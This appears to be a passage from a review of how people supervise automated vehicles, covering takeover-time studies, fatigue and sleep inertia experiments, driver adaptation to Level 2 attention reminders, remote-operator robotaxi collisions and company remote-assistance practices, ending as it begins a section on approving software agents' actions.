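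The rising side of the curve mostly reflects improved safety, and the evidence for it is fairly good. On the falling side, Liang and colleagues expect safety to stay high and attribute the decline mainly to inefficiency and a worse experience for the driver. A researcher who counted only crashes might therefore see a curve that rises and then levels off. False alarms are the exception, because they can lead a driver to ignore a genuine request, which may cause a crash.

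The curve is a qualitative proposal, and Liang and colleagues call for experiments to measure it. One difficulty is that takeover time itself depends on the time budget. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers with a longer budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average to act. Software that set the budget by predicting how long a driver needed would therefore have to account for the budget's effect on that time.

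### What makes drivers faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how different conditions affect average takeover time. The baseline is an urgent takeover at Level 3 or above, with an audible request and a visual secondary task. The driver is not holding a device and does not need to account for other traffic. Each row of the table changes one of these conditions.

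| Condition | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 or above | 1.62 s |
| No visual secondary task | 1.95 s |
| Secondary task on a handheld device | 2.71 s |
| Other traffic to take into account | 2.58 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |
| No sound in the request | 2.66 s |
| Vibration added to the request | 1.80 s |

Urgency has the largest effect. "High" urgency here means a risk of collision within eight seconds or an instruction to react as fast as possible. Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time, so the 3.43 seconds at low urgency probably reflects how quickly they choose to respond as well as how quickly they can.

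Among secondary tasks, holding a device delays drivers most. Comparisons within the same studies put the delay at 1.33 seconds, longer than the model's estimate. Moving an arm from the device to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the request. Mentally demanding tasks had no clear effect on takeover time in this analysis. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, conclude instead that more complex tasks generally lengthen it, but acknowledge that researchers disagree. Some of the complex tasks they list also occupy the hands, which may explain part of the difference. A demanding task can also reduce the quality of a takeover without slowing it.

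Traffic slows takeover because drivers have to look around before choosing what to do. In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, young drivers without a secondary task took over in an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Speed affects takeover quality. In *Quality of control takeover following disengagements in semi-automated vehicles*, by Favaro, Seewald and colleagues, cars' maximum drift off course in a simulator more than doubled at higher speeds.

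Findings on the effect of age are mixed. Wu and colleagues report that older people generally take over more slowly, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent difference, even though some of the studies they reviewed compared people aged about 20 and about 70. In the experiment by Favaro and colleagues, older participants drifted no further than younger ones. Older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously or becoming less absorbed in the secondary task. These results may not apply to people over 80, whom Zhang and colleagues recommend including in future studies.

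Practice with takeovers makes drivers faster. On average, participants responded a second sooner the second time they took over in an experiment. According to Schnebelen and colleagues, people with more driving experience take over better than novices but not sooner. Schnebelen and colleagues also describe a study in which hands-on training shortened takeover times without improving where drivers looked. Training drivers to take the wheel sooner may therefore not help with the harder parts of a takeover, such as knowing where to look.

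### Working memory and collisions

Schnebelen and colleagues also examined why some drivers crashed and others didn't in the same situation. Participants took nine tests of attention and mental ability. In one test of spatial working memory, they reproduced the sequence in which squares lit up on a grid, and the sequence became longer after each success. Age and two measures of driving experience brought the total to 15 possible predictors.

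The best statistical model used five of these. Drivers were more likely to avoid a collision if they had better spatial working memory, could follow a moving ball more closely with a mouse, or drove more kilometres a year. Working memory was the strongest predictor. Drivers who could remember sequences two squares longer had 56% higher estimated odds of success. This makes sense because drivers had about five seconds to notice the first of the faster cars and then had to remember it once it was in their blind spot. Drivers who avoided a collision also recalled the surrounding traffic better afterwards.

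The other two predictors were tests of inhibition, the ability to ignore distractions or stop a planned action. Surprisingly, drivers who did better on these tests were more likely to crash. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that such drivers had shut out the road while they were reading and found it harder to switch their attention back to it. The explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

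The model classified 80 of the 113 drivers correctly, while predicting success for every driver would have been right for 63. It identified only 30 of the 50 drivers who crashed, so a manufacturer could not safely use it to decide who may drive such a car.

The model may also fit these drivers better than it would fit others. The researchers compared all 32,767 combinations of the 15 predictors and kept one of the two that performed best. They tested each combination on drivers left out of the calculation, but some would still do well by luck. They also randomly shuffled the chosen predictors 10,000 times, and no shuffled version did as well as the original. However, they appear to have shuffled the data only after choosing the predictors, so this check doesn't correct for the search. Only two of the individual test scores differed significantly between drivers who crashed and drivers who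 didn't, and neither difference would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The link with working memory is plausible, and an earlier study found something similar for steering stability, but it needs confirmation with new drivers and other situations.

### Alarms people expect

Participants in a takeover experiment usually know that they will have to take over at some point. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the same people took part in more than one condition, which means many participants had experienced a takeover before some of the measurements. Drivers who could anticipate a request, for example from the weather or a regular schedule, responded about half a second sooner. By contrast, the owner of a reliable car may go months without a request and forget what it sounds like.

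Schnebelen and colleagues reduced this problem by giving each participant only one critical takeover. But participants had practised switching the automation off shortly beforehand, and the automated drive lasted only about seven minutes. The researchers also excluded five of the original 118 participants because of technical problems or improper takeovers. The improper takeovers included losing control and not responding at all, which would be among the most important cases in real driving.

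Many of the studies in the meta-analysis had only about 20 participants. A study that small can detect a large difference between averages, but it would usually include nobody from the slowest 1.6% of drivers. Combining the averages of many small studies doesn't solve this problem, so Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish the time of every takeover.

Simulators are probably more reliable for comparing conditions than for measuring exact takeover times. If holding a phone slows people in a simulator, it probably slows them on the road too, but not necessarily by 1.33 seconds. Simulators also let researchers decide when the takeover request comes, whereas on the road the software must first detect a problem. In tests of hands-free Level 2 driving in real traffic, some steering errors triggered an urgent warning while others let the car drift without one, and drivers' reaction times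 differed between the two.

A warning may come too late to be useful. Suppose a car warns its driver half a second before it leaves its lane. The shortest average takeover time in the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues collected was 0.69 seconds, so even a typical driver in that condition would still be reacting when the car left its lane.

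## Experiments on fatigue, sleepiness and waking

Takeover experiments often last only a few minutes, so drivers have little time to become tired. On a longer journey, three conditions can leave a driver slow or confused when the takeover request comes. Passive fatigue comes from long, monotonous monitoring and can affect someone who slept well. Sleepiness comes from too little sleep, many hours awake or the body clock, which lowers alertness at night. Sleep inertia is the grogginess that follows waking.

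These conditions overlap, but a driver may be fatigued without being drowsy, as Liang and colleagues point out. They also call for different remedies. Giving the driver a task may relieve passive fatigue, but it can't replace lost sleep. A nap can reduce sleepiness but causes sleep inertia when the driver wakes.

Researchers measure tiredness in four main ways.

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
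|---|---|---|
| Karolinska Sleepiness Scale | People rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy, struggling to stay awake) | Depends on how well people judge their own state |
| Eye closure | A camera or observer records how long the eyelids stay shut | People can stop paying attention with their eyes open |
| Brain recordings (EEG) | Electrodes on the scalp pick up electrical activity, which slows as sleep deepens | Needs electrodes, and movement disturbs the signal |
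| Reaction test | People press a button as soon as a signal appears | Interrupts the drive, so it usually comes afterwards |

### Supervising a car after an ordinary night

*Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues, 2021) describes a NASA laboratory experiment on 59 people who kept to their usual sleep schedules. Wrist monitors worn for two weeks showed they slept about six hours a night on average. During a single daytime visit, each person drove a simulated car for about 48 minutes and supervised a self-driving one for the same time, in random order. The route was a country road with light traffic.

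In both drives, participants kept both hands on the wheel and pressed a button when they saw a road sign. The self-driving car never issued a takeover request. Nineteen people took part in the first study, 20 in a repeat of it, and 20 in a version with music they had chosen. The researchers counted slow rolling eye movements, which appear as a person begins to fall asleep. After each drive, participants rated their sleepiness and did a five-minute reaction test.

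| Average per person, supervising / driving | First study | Repeat | With music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rolling eye movements | 14.5 / 5.0 | 6.9 / 0.8 | 5.8 / 0.8 |
| Self-rated sleepiness (1 to 9) | 6.9 / 5.4 | 6.6 / 5.5 | 5.9 / 4.7 |
| Reaction time afterwards, in milliseconds | 318 / 302 | 294 / 273 | 265 / 263 |
| Reactions slower than half a second | 2.3 / 1.0 | 1.7 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.8 |

All three studies found statistically significant differences in eye movements and self-rated sleepiness. Reaction time differed significantly only in the repeat, perhaps because the first study had usable reaction data from only nine people. Very slow reactions were significantly more common after supervising in both studies without music. Music seemed to protect performance on the reaction test, but people who listened to it still drifted towards sleep more often when supervising.

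Flynn-Evans and colleagues compare the slower reactions to those of people with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.5 grams per litre. This comparison covers only one simple test, so the two groups would not necessarily drive equally badly. A delay of about 20 milliseconds would hardly matter in a takeover with a seven-second time budget. The eye movements are more worrying, because a driver who falls asleep may miss the request entirely. No one in this experiment had to take over, so the number who would have failed is unknown.

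"Latent" in the title means that the sleepiness was already there. The same people did both drives on the same day, so they needed sleep about equally in each, and the work of driving probably hid that need. In the repeat study, people who usually slept less had more slow eye movements when they supervised but not when they drove. The first study showed a similar trend, but it was not significant.

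Results from real roads suggest that lost sleep can increase drivers' sleepiness more than automation does. *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness* compared manual and Level 2 driving among 89 people on a Swedish motorway. Driving at night without enough sleep made them markedly sleepier, while partial automation had only a slight effect. Castritius (2024) cites evidence that professional drivers rate themselves as sleepier during truck platooning, in which a truck automatically follows the one ahead, than when driving manually.

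### Takeovers by tired drivers

Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2019) write in *Asleep at the automated wheel* that drivers may tire faster with automation because they have little to do and the surroundings are monotonous. They tested this with 60 drivers aged 18 to 87 in a simulator in Braunschweig, according to *Tiredness and level 3*, a report by UDV, the German insurers' accident research group. Half the drivers had slept just under five hours and came in the evening. The others had slept nearly eight hours and came during the day. In each half, 15 people drove manually and 15 rode in a Level 3 car with nothing else to do.

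Trained observers watched each driver's face on video every five minutes and rated tiredness from signs such as yawning and long eye closures. UDV reports roughly when half the drivers in a group had become moderately tired, meaning they closed their eyes for up to a second, stared or stretched.

| | Automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Short night | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Normal night | 35 minutes | Few signs of tiredness after an hour |

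Well-rested people in the automated car became tired at about the same rate as sleep-deprived people who were driving. With 15 people in each group, the exact times are uncertain. The comparison between short and normal nights also mixes lost sleep with time of day, but the comparison between automated and manual driving doesn't.

The researchers triggered a takeover request when the sleep-deprived drivers became moderately tired, and after about an hour for the other drivers. Heavy rain had begun, and five seconds after the request the vehicle ahead braked from 120 to 80 km/h. Ninety per cent of drivers in the automated car looked at the road within a second, had their hands and feet in position within three to four seconds, and had switched off the automation within six to seven. But they needed 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirror and the speedometer, up to six seconds longer than people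 who had been driving all along. UDV treats these glances as a sign of situation awareness, although drivers can look without taking in what they see.

Despite the late glances, the drivers handled the braking vehicle about as well as those who had been driving manually. This result calls for some caution because the automation stayed on until the driver switched it off. If a driver took longer than five seconds, it may have started braking first. The experiment also ended the sleep-deprived group's automated drive at a moderate level of tiredness, before it became extreme.

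UDV concludes that a Level 3 drive in which the driver has nothing to do should last no more than 15 minutes. It bases this limit on a significant rise in tiredness ratings between 10 and 15 minutes, rather than on worse takeovers after 15 minutes. The limit is therefore a cautious recommendation about how long people can be expected to monitor a car, and doesn't establish when they become unable to drive it.

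Feldhütter, Hecht and Bengler also studied fatigue in *Fahrerspezifische Aspekte beim hochautomatisierten Fahren*, a research project on drivers in highly automated cars. In one experiment, people spent an hour in a simulated automated car under conditions that encouraged either fatigue or, through activities they chose, alertness. A quarter of those in the fatigue condition showed strong signs of fatigue or fell asleep at some point, but when they took over at the end of the hour, they did no worse than the alert group.

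This null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the signs of fatigue were temporary and appeared mainly after 20 to 40 minutes, while the takeover came after 60. People who had dozed off earlier may have recovered by then. If three-quarters of the group never became very tired, the group average could also hide worse takeovers by the other quarter.

Another experiment avoided the first problem by triggering takeover requests according to how drowsy each driver was. Even extremely drowsy drivers noticed the request and responded, and drowsiness had no statistically significant effect on takeover time. But the takeover was simple, and the experiment could not measure how well they drove afterwards.

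In a further experiment, 73 people rode in an automated car for 50 minutes while doing either a stimulating quiz or a monotonous monitoring task. Those with the monotonous task took over less well. UDV suggests giving drivers a secondary task that the car controls, presumably so that the car can stop the task when they need to take over. This would reduce passive fatigue but add some distraction, so the task should at least leave the driver's hands free.

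### Waking a driver

Some Level 4 cars may let the driver sleep for part of a journey and then ask for a takeover. In *Strategic naps in automated driving* (2025), Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues tested what happens after such a nap. They analysed the drivers' brain activity and heart rate in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025). They asked 24 volunteers to sleep no more than four hours the night before each of three evening sessions. In a simulator, the volunteers could sleep for 20, 40 or 60 minutes in a reclined seat while the car drove itself.

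The takeover request raised the seat and sounded a warning. If the driver did not press a button within 30 seconds, the car would stop. The road was straight and empty during the takeover, and the volunteers then drove in town for five to ten minutes. For comparison, each volunteer also took over after a five-minute automated drive spent listening to a podcast to stay awake.

Sleep outside the dreaming (REM) stage has three stages, from N1, the lightest, to N3, the deepest. The team used EEG to identify the stage in the 30 seconds before each request. In the 72 drives with a chance to nap, the person was in N1 in 10, N2 in 34 and N3 in 3. The person was already awake in 20, and the recording was too poor to tell in the other 5.

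The sleep stage drivers woke from affected how they drove afterwards, but the length of the nap made little difference. Drivers made more errors after waking from N2 or N3 than when they had already been awake. Takeover time was clearly longer after N1, but after N2 or N3 there was only a trend that was not statistically significant. A driver who wakes from deeper sleep may therefore take over about as quickly as one who was already awake, but drive worse afterwards.

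Nap length matters little partly because it doesn't determine when a person falls asleep or how deeply they sleep. One person may lie awake for half of a 40-minute nap, while another may reach stage N2 sleep within 20 minutes. A 20-minute limit on naps is easy to enforce but can't guarantee a light awakening.

### The arousal paradox

Tomzig and colleagues found mixed signs of arousal in people who had just woken. This conflicts with the common treatment of arousal as a single scale from deep sleep to excitement, on which these people should have a slow EEG, a low heart rate and a feeling of sleepiness. After people woke from N2 or N3, their EEG during the takeover contained more of the slow activity associated with sleep than the EEG of people who had already been awake. Delta activity, the slowest kind, was nearly twice as strong, according to the statistical model.

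Yet their heart rate was about 9.5 beats per minute higher in the first 30 seconds of manual driving, and fast "beta" activity in the EEG increased. Both are usually signs of high arousal. People with more delta activity tended to have a higher heart rate and to feel sleepier.

Tomzig and colleagues suspect that stress may make the heart race when a driver wakes to an alarm and has to think quickly with a brain that is still slow. Stress could also explain the takeover times, if people who woke from deeper sleep hurried to take control and people who woke from N1 did not. This fits the results, but the experiment had no calm awakening for comparison, so it can't separate the effects of stress from those of waking.

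The researchers also didn't control which sleep stage people woke from. Those who reached N2 may have been sleepier to begin with, which could have contributed to their errors. Only three awakenings came from N3, so the results provide little evidence about waking from the deepest sleep. Even the people who were awake had slept only about four hours the night before, so the newly woken drivers would probably have looked worse if compared with rested ones.

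### Judging one's own fatigue

Self-ratings contain some information about fatigue. In the NASA experiment, people felt sleepier after supervising the car, and their eye movements were consistent with this. People who listened to music also felt sleepier even though their reaction times hardly changed, so their ratings reflected something that the reaction test did not detect.

The ratings are much less reliable for deciding whether a particular person can take over now. Tomzig and colleagues compared each person's ratings across drives with their EEG and found a correlation of 0.48 between self-rated sleepiness and delta activity, which means that one measure accounts for about 23% of the variation in the other. After waking from N1, people also felt sleepier, although their delta activity was not significantly higher.

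People misjudge their fatigue partly because how tired they feel depends on what they are doing. In the first NASA study, the same people averaged 5.4 on the sleepiness scale after driving and 6.9 after supervising. Steering, checking mirrors and adjusting speed can hide sleepiness, so a driver about to switch on the automation may honestly report feeling fine but be struggling to stay awake 40 minutes later.

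Drivers who have just woken seem to know that they are groggy. In the nap experiment, they reported more sleepiness whichever stage of sleep they woke from, and a racing heart was associated with feeling sleepier. But they gave these ratings after taking over, and software that relies on self-report needs them earlier, when the driver is asleep or dozing and can't give them.

A system could regularly ask drivers to confirm that they are alert. However, people in the NASA experiment drifted towards sleep even though they pressed a button whenever they saw a road sign. Someone can respond to a prompt between two lapses. Drivers may also answer dishonestly, since they could lose the use of the automation if they admit to being tired. Kovac, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*, recommend that workplaces help identify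 people with severe sleep inertia without discouraging them from reporting themselves or others.

Software that estimates the chance of error from the driver's own rating at the start of a journey will therefore tend to hand over too many decisions later. Measuring eye closure doesn't rely on the driver's honesty or self-knowledge, though UDV warns that technical systems can't assess a driver's condition with certainty.

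### How much an alarm restores

Alarms restore response speed better than they restore other aspects of performance. Drowsy drivers usually respond to an alarm within seconds. In the nap experiment, the average takeover time was 16.4 seconds, including the drives in which people had stayed awake. That is much longer than the averages for distracted drivers, but people had 30 seconds to take over and may have used some of that time because it was available.

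Drivers who have been asleep take even longer to take over when there is no time pressure. Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) let nine people take over at their own pace after naps in 33 simulated drives. Takeovers took 1.5 minutes on average and about 3.5 minutes at the slowest. *Sleep and take-over in automated driving* (2020) argues that the several seconds suggested by experiments on distraction are too short for a sleeper, who also has to adjust the seat and recover.

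Control of the car recovers more slowly than the response to the alarm. By 30 to 60 seconds after the takeover, Tomzig and colleagues no longer found a significant difference in EEG or heart rate between people who had woken from deeper sleep and people who had been awake. But the extra driving errors appeared in recordings covering several minutes. A normal EEG reading after one minute is therefore weak evidence that someone is fit to drive, especially because scalp electrodes don't show what is happening deeper in the brain.

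*Sleep in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same team, also gives little sign of a quick recovery. It reports that sleepy people's driving got worse over time, while people with sleep inertia drove at a fairly constant, low standard.

The driving experiments offer less evidence about judgement. In the nap experiment, drivers took over on an empty road, so they had no difficult decision to make as they woke. Kovac and colleagues report that sleep inertia impairs decision-making and problem-solving in other settings. In their own accounts after the event, firefighters have blamed it for navigation errors that delayed their arrival, and ambulance staff have blamed it for sending the wrong team to an incident in a very different area.

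According to Kovac and colleagues, some studies found normal performance within minutes of waking, while others found that sleep inertia lasted up to two hours. It tends to be worse after deep sleep, after earlier sleep loss and between about three and five in the morning. A literature review for EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, included 45 studies of how long sleep inertia lasts but only four of why it affects some people more than others. Designers therefore have little basis for setting a different waiting time for each driver.

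The distance a car covers at 110 km/h shows how early it would have to wake its driver under different assumptions.

| Time allowed | Where the figure comes from | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 16.4 seconds | Average takeover time with a 30-second limit | 500 metres |
| 1.5 minutes | Average after a nap without time pressure | 2.8 km |
| 3.5 minutes | Slowest takeover without time pressure | 6.4 km |
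| 15 to 20 minutes | Aviation guidelines for pilots returning to duty after a nap | 28 to 37 km |
| 30 minutes | Delay that Kovac and colleagues propose before work | 55 km |

A car can plan 30 minutes ahead for a driver to take over at a particular motorway exit, but not for a sudden snowstorm or a failed sensor, so it has to handle those by itself while the driver is asleep. Pilots face the same difficulty when a problem interrupts a nap. Tomzig and colleagues mention a 2011 Air Canada flight on which the first officer returned to duty less than a minute after waking. The incident that followed injured seven passengers, and investigators identified sleep inertia as the main cause.

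Caffeine before a nap and light on waking have both reduced sleep inertia in experiments. Some emergency workers wind down the car windows or run to their vehicles to wake themselves up, but Kovac and colleagues found no strong evidence that cold air or exercise helps. Caffeine has to be taken before the nap, so the person needs to know roughly when the nap will end. Workers on call don't know this, and neither does a driver whose car may run into an unexpected problem.

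Shift workers also start work with a larger sleep debt than most experiments allow for. UDV notes that truck drivers and shift workers often lose sleep over several days, whereas its own participants had one short night. Kovac and colleagues suggest that teams stagger their naps so that one person is always awake for critical tasks. A lone driver cannot do this, and it protects a team only if the person awake is still alert. Someone who has stayed up while colleagues slept may be the most tired member of the team.

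## Records of people supervising deployed cars and software agents

People in the fatigue experiments used the automation for a few minutes or hours with researchers nearby, but someone who owns a partly automated car may use it every working day for years. Records of everyday use can show habits that take weeks to form and what people do on their own trips. These records come from cameras in volunteers' cars, crash reports to regulators and the logs of software companies.

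The weakness of these records is that nobody controls the conditions. Drivers choose when to switch the automation on, and companies choose which figures to publish. Logs also usually show what a person did but not what they should have done, so readers may disagree about whether the person was negligent or used good judgement.

### A month with partial automation

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit cars with cameras and sensors and let people drive them on ordinary trips. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, ran with MIT's AgeLab. Twenty-nine Boston-area commuters each used a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also steers. After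 about 90 minutes of training, participants drove the car as they would their own.

Analysts then went through the video second by second and noted when the driver was doing a "visual-manual" task, one that takes the eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming. They included only driving above 25 mph on motorways and similar roads. Volvo's dealer updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers compared three groups: group A drove before both updates, group B between them and group C after them.

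| Group | Time on such tasks when driving manually, weeks 1–2 / 3–4 | Time on such tasks with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 / 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 / 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% / 16.8% | 5.7% / 18.8% | 1.6 / 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% / 9.6% | 7.4% / 24.7% | 2.4 / 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% / 18.7% | 31.8% / 33.7% | 18.0 / 7.9 |

At first, groups A and B paid more attention with Pilot Assist than without it. By the second half of the month, they spent more than three times as much of their Pilot Assist time on other tasks. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. A researcher testing first-time users in a simulator would therefore have seen groups A and B at their most careful.

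These percentages come from very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the second half of the month, so 24.7% of that time is about nine minutes, and a few minutes of different behavior could have changed the figure a good deal. The increase was statistically significant in group B but not in group A.

Hands-free driving varied even more between groups. Group A went from having both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of Pilot Assist time to 6.2%, while group B almost never let go. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, an account of an earlier study, reported that drivers who were used to Pilot Assist were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. But the Volvo drivers in that study largely overlap with group A, so it isn't independent support.

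Group C differed from the others in several ways that could explain its distraction. Its training emphasised the benefits of the systems, while the training for A and B emphasised their limits. It was also the only group to drive after the second update, which changed the warnings telling drivers to hold the wheel. Group C's drivers spent more than twice as long on these roads as those in either other group, and held a phone for 9% of the time overall, compared with 1.9% in A and 0.8% in B. The researchers could not separate the effects of these differences.

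Drivers may also have switched on Pilot Assist because they wanted to eat or use their phone. In that case, the automation partly shifted distraction to quieter stretches of road rather than causing it. Distraction did not consistently increase with adaptive cruise control alone, which suggests that automated steering accounted for the increase with Pilot Assist, though drivers also chose when to use the steering.

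The study measured the tasks drivers did but not whether they missed hazards. With Pilot Assist, an average episode in group C lasted 18 or 19 seconds, long enough for a car at the study's average speed to travel about half a kilometre. The driver may have looked up several times in that time. On the other hand, drivers who know about the cameras may behave better than usual. Reagan and colleagues cite other naturalistic studies that also found drivers spent more time looking down or inside the car, and federal investigations that linked inattention to fatal crashes.

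### How drivers adapt to attention reminders

Many Level 2 cars issue reminders to keep the driver attentive. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study by IIHS and AgeLab researchers of how such reminders affected 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and had never used partial automation before. The drivers covered more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, according to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024). That is about one warning every three miles. The drivers responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel.

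Quartz reports that between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders increased by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%. Only 16 warnings in the whole study escalated until the car locked the driver out of the system. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel sooner after each warning ended, which suggests that they had learned how little the system required. Looking only at escalations could therefore make drivers seem more attentive than they were.

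The car used steering wheel movement as a sign of attention. Roughly half the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but hadn't moved it enough for the sensor to register. For an attentive driver, such a warning is a false alarm, and the quickest way to stop it is to nudge the wheel. A driver reading a message can also nudge the wheel and keep reading, without deliberately trying to defeat the monitor.

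The percentages are uncertain because the study had only 14 drivers, but it shows why a prompt response to a reminder is poor evidence that a driver could take over. People in the NASA experiment also kept pressing a button at road signs while drifting towards sleep, and nudging a wheel requires even less awareness of the road.

### Five collisions under remote driving

A driverless car may have a remote operator, who either steers the vehicle (remote driving) or advises the software while it keeps control (remote assistance). In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff worked, and nearly all replied that these staff do not drive. For example, Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the design of Aurora's driverless trucks doesn't allow remote control of steering, braking or acceleration.

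In its reply to Markey of 26 March 2026, Tesla said that remote operators may drive one of its robotaxis only when every other way of getting it moving has failed. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph.

Tesla's crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, include five collisions while a remote operator was driving. The details below come from UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, except for the speed of the Houston collision, which Electrek (2026) reported.

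| Date and place | What the remote operator did | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Turned left over a kerb and into a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Hit a barrier at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Hit a tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | Hit a parked car while passing between it and a concrete mixer | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | Hit a dumpster while driving through an alley | 1 mph |

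Neither of the cars that hit a fence or barrier in Austin had passengers aboard, but both carried a safety monitor, an employee who watches over the trip. Infobae's *Tesla admite que registró dos accidentes de robotaxis conducidos por teleoperadores* (2026) reports that the fence collision caused no injuries, but Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control* reports that the monitor had minor injuries.

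*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a later newsletter by a critic of Tesla, also counts five such collisions among the 43 robotaxi crashes the company had reported up to September 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote operator took over.

Unlike drivers with a seven-second time budget, these operators were already available, and the car was usually standing still, so they could have looked around before moving it. They still hit fixed objects. The published accounts don't identify the cause, which might have been a poor camera view, a delay in the video link or a misjudgement.

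In the two collisions with a safety monitor aboard, the monitor was closer to the obstacle than the remote operator but did not prevent the impact. Both monitors had asked for remote help, so they may have assumed that the operator could see what they saw. If so, the monitor and the operator were not independent checks on each other.

### Why there is no error rate for remote drivers

Calculating a human error probability from five collisions requires knowing how often remote operators drove. If Tesla's remote operators had driven cars 50 times, five collisions would mean a collision in 10% of interventions, compared with 0.01% if they had driven 50,000 times. Both rates are consistent with what Tesla has published, because *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

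Markey had also asked about crashes in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla didn't answer that question in its reply, although at least two of the five collisions had already happened. Until May 2026, Tesla also had NHTSA withhold the written narrative of every crash as confidential, while its competitors filed detailed accounts, according to Electrek.

Counting the collisions takes some care. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, identifies report 13781-15395 as formally classifying the crash as a remote-operator collision. But Motorhead found that two of the five reports did not mark a remote operator in the relevant field, so a search of that field alone would miss them. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* that reports may be incomplete or unverified. It also cautions against using them to compare manufacturers' safety, because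 they are not adjusted for the number of vehicles or the miles driven.

Remote driving accounts for about 12% of Tesla's reported robotaxi crashes. If it really is a last resort, used at no more than 10 mph, it must account for a much smaller share of the miles. Remote operators therefore probably crash more often per mile than the software does. But they take over when the car is already stuck, often in a tight space, where the software might do no better. Comparing them with ordinary drivers is even less fair, because most drivers who touched a dumpster at 1 mph would never report it.

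Motorhead adds that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describes a remote operator driving. This confirms that these companies work differently from Tesla, but it isn't evidence that their remote staff are more skilled, since those staff don't drive.

### Waymo's remote assistance

According to Waymo's letter to Markey of 17 February 2026, its remote agents do not monitor particular cars. In an ambiguous situation, the software sends a question to whichever qualified agent is free. An answer takes seconds on average, and the car keeps driving in the meantime. The software can reject the advice, and it resolves the vast majority of questions before an agent answers.

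This arrangement depends little on a person being available. Like an agent following an HA strategy, the car requests help but can act without it, and it can pull over if it loses the connection. Waymo has a tool that would let a specially trained employee move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February, nobody had used it outside training.

Waymo (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This low ratio is a poor guide to how often agents intervene. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each answer takes 30 seconds. Seventy agents working continuously could then give about 1.4 million answers a week, or more than three for each of Waymo's roughly 400,000 weekly rides. The actual number of answers may be far lower, since agents presumably spend part of their time waiting.

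Markey's report pays particular attention to latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half its agents work. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car moving at 9 mph travels about 1.2 metres in that time, which could matter beside a construction barrier. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters for remote assistance when the agent needs several seconds to answer. Tesla, whose staff may drive cars remotely, published no latency figures.

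Wrong advice is a greater risk. A report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office describes a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. All the companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But software that requests help because it can't interpret a scene may also be unable to tell that the answer is wrong. It can more easily check a suggested path for obstacles than detect that a person has misread a legal signal. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, and Waymo withheld its records of such events as confidential.

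The letters also describe how companies try to keep remote staff alert. One Waymo shift runs from 9 pm to 6 am, and agents who feel tired can log out, and the system then reassigns their work. Aurora uses 12-hour day and night shifts and trains staff to manage fatigue. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, asks agents before each shift whether they are well rested, and a manager also assesses them. Answers given before a shift have the same weakness as drivers' ratings before a journey. None of the three companies reports how often its agents make mistakes at different points in a shift.

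### Approving what software agents do

Users of software agents have a task similar to that of remote assistants, but they usually oversee work on their own computers. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands for software developers. By default, it originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users could also choose auto-approval, which let it proceed without asking.

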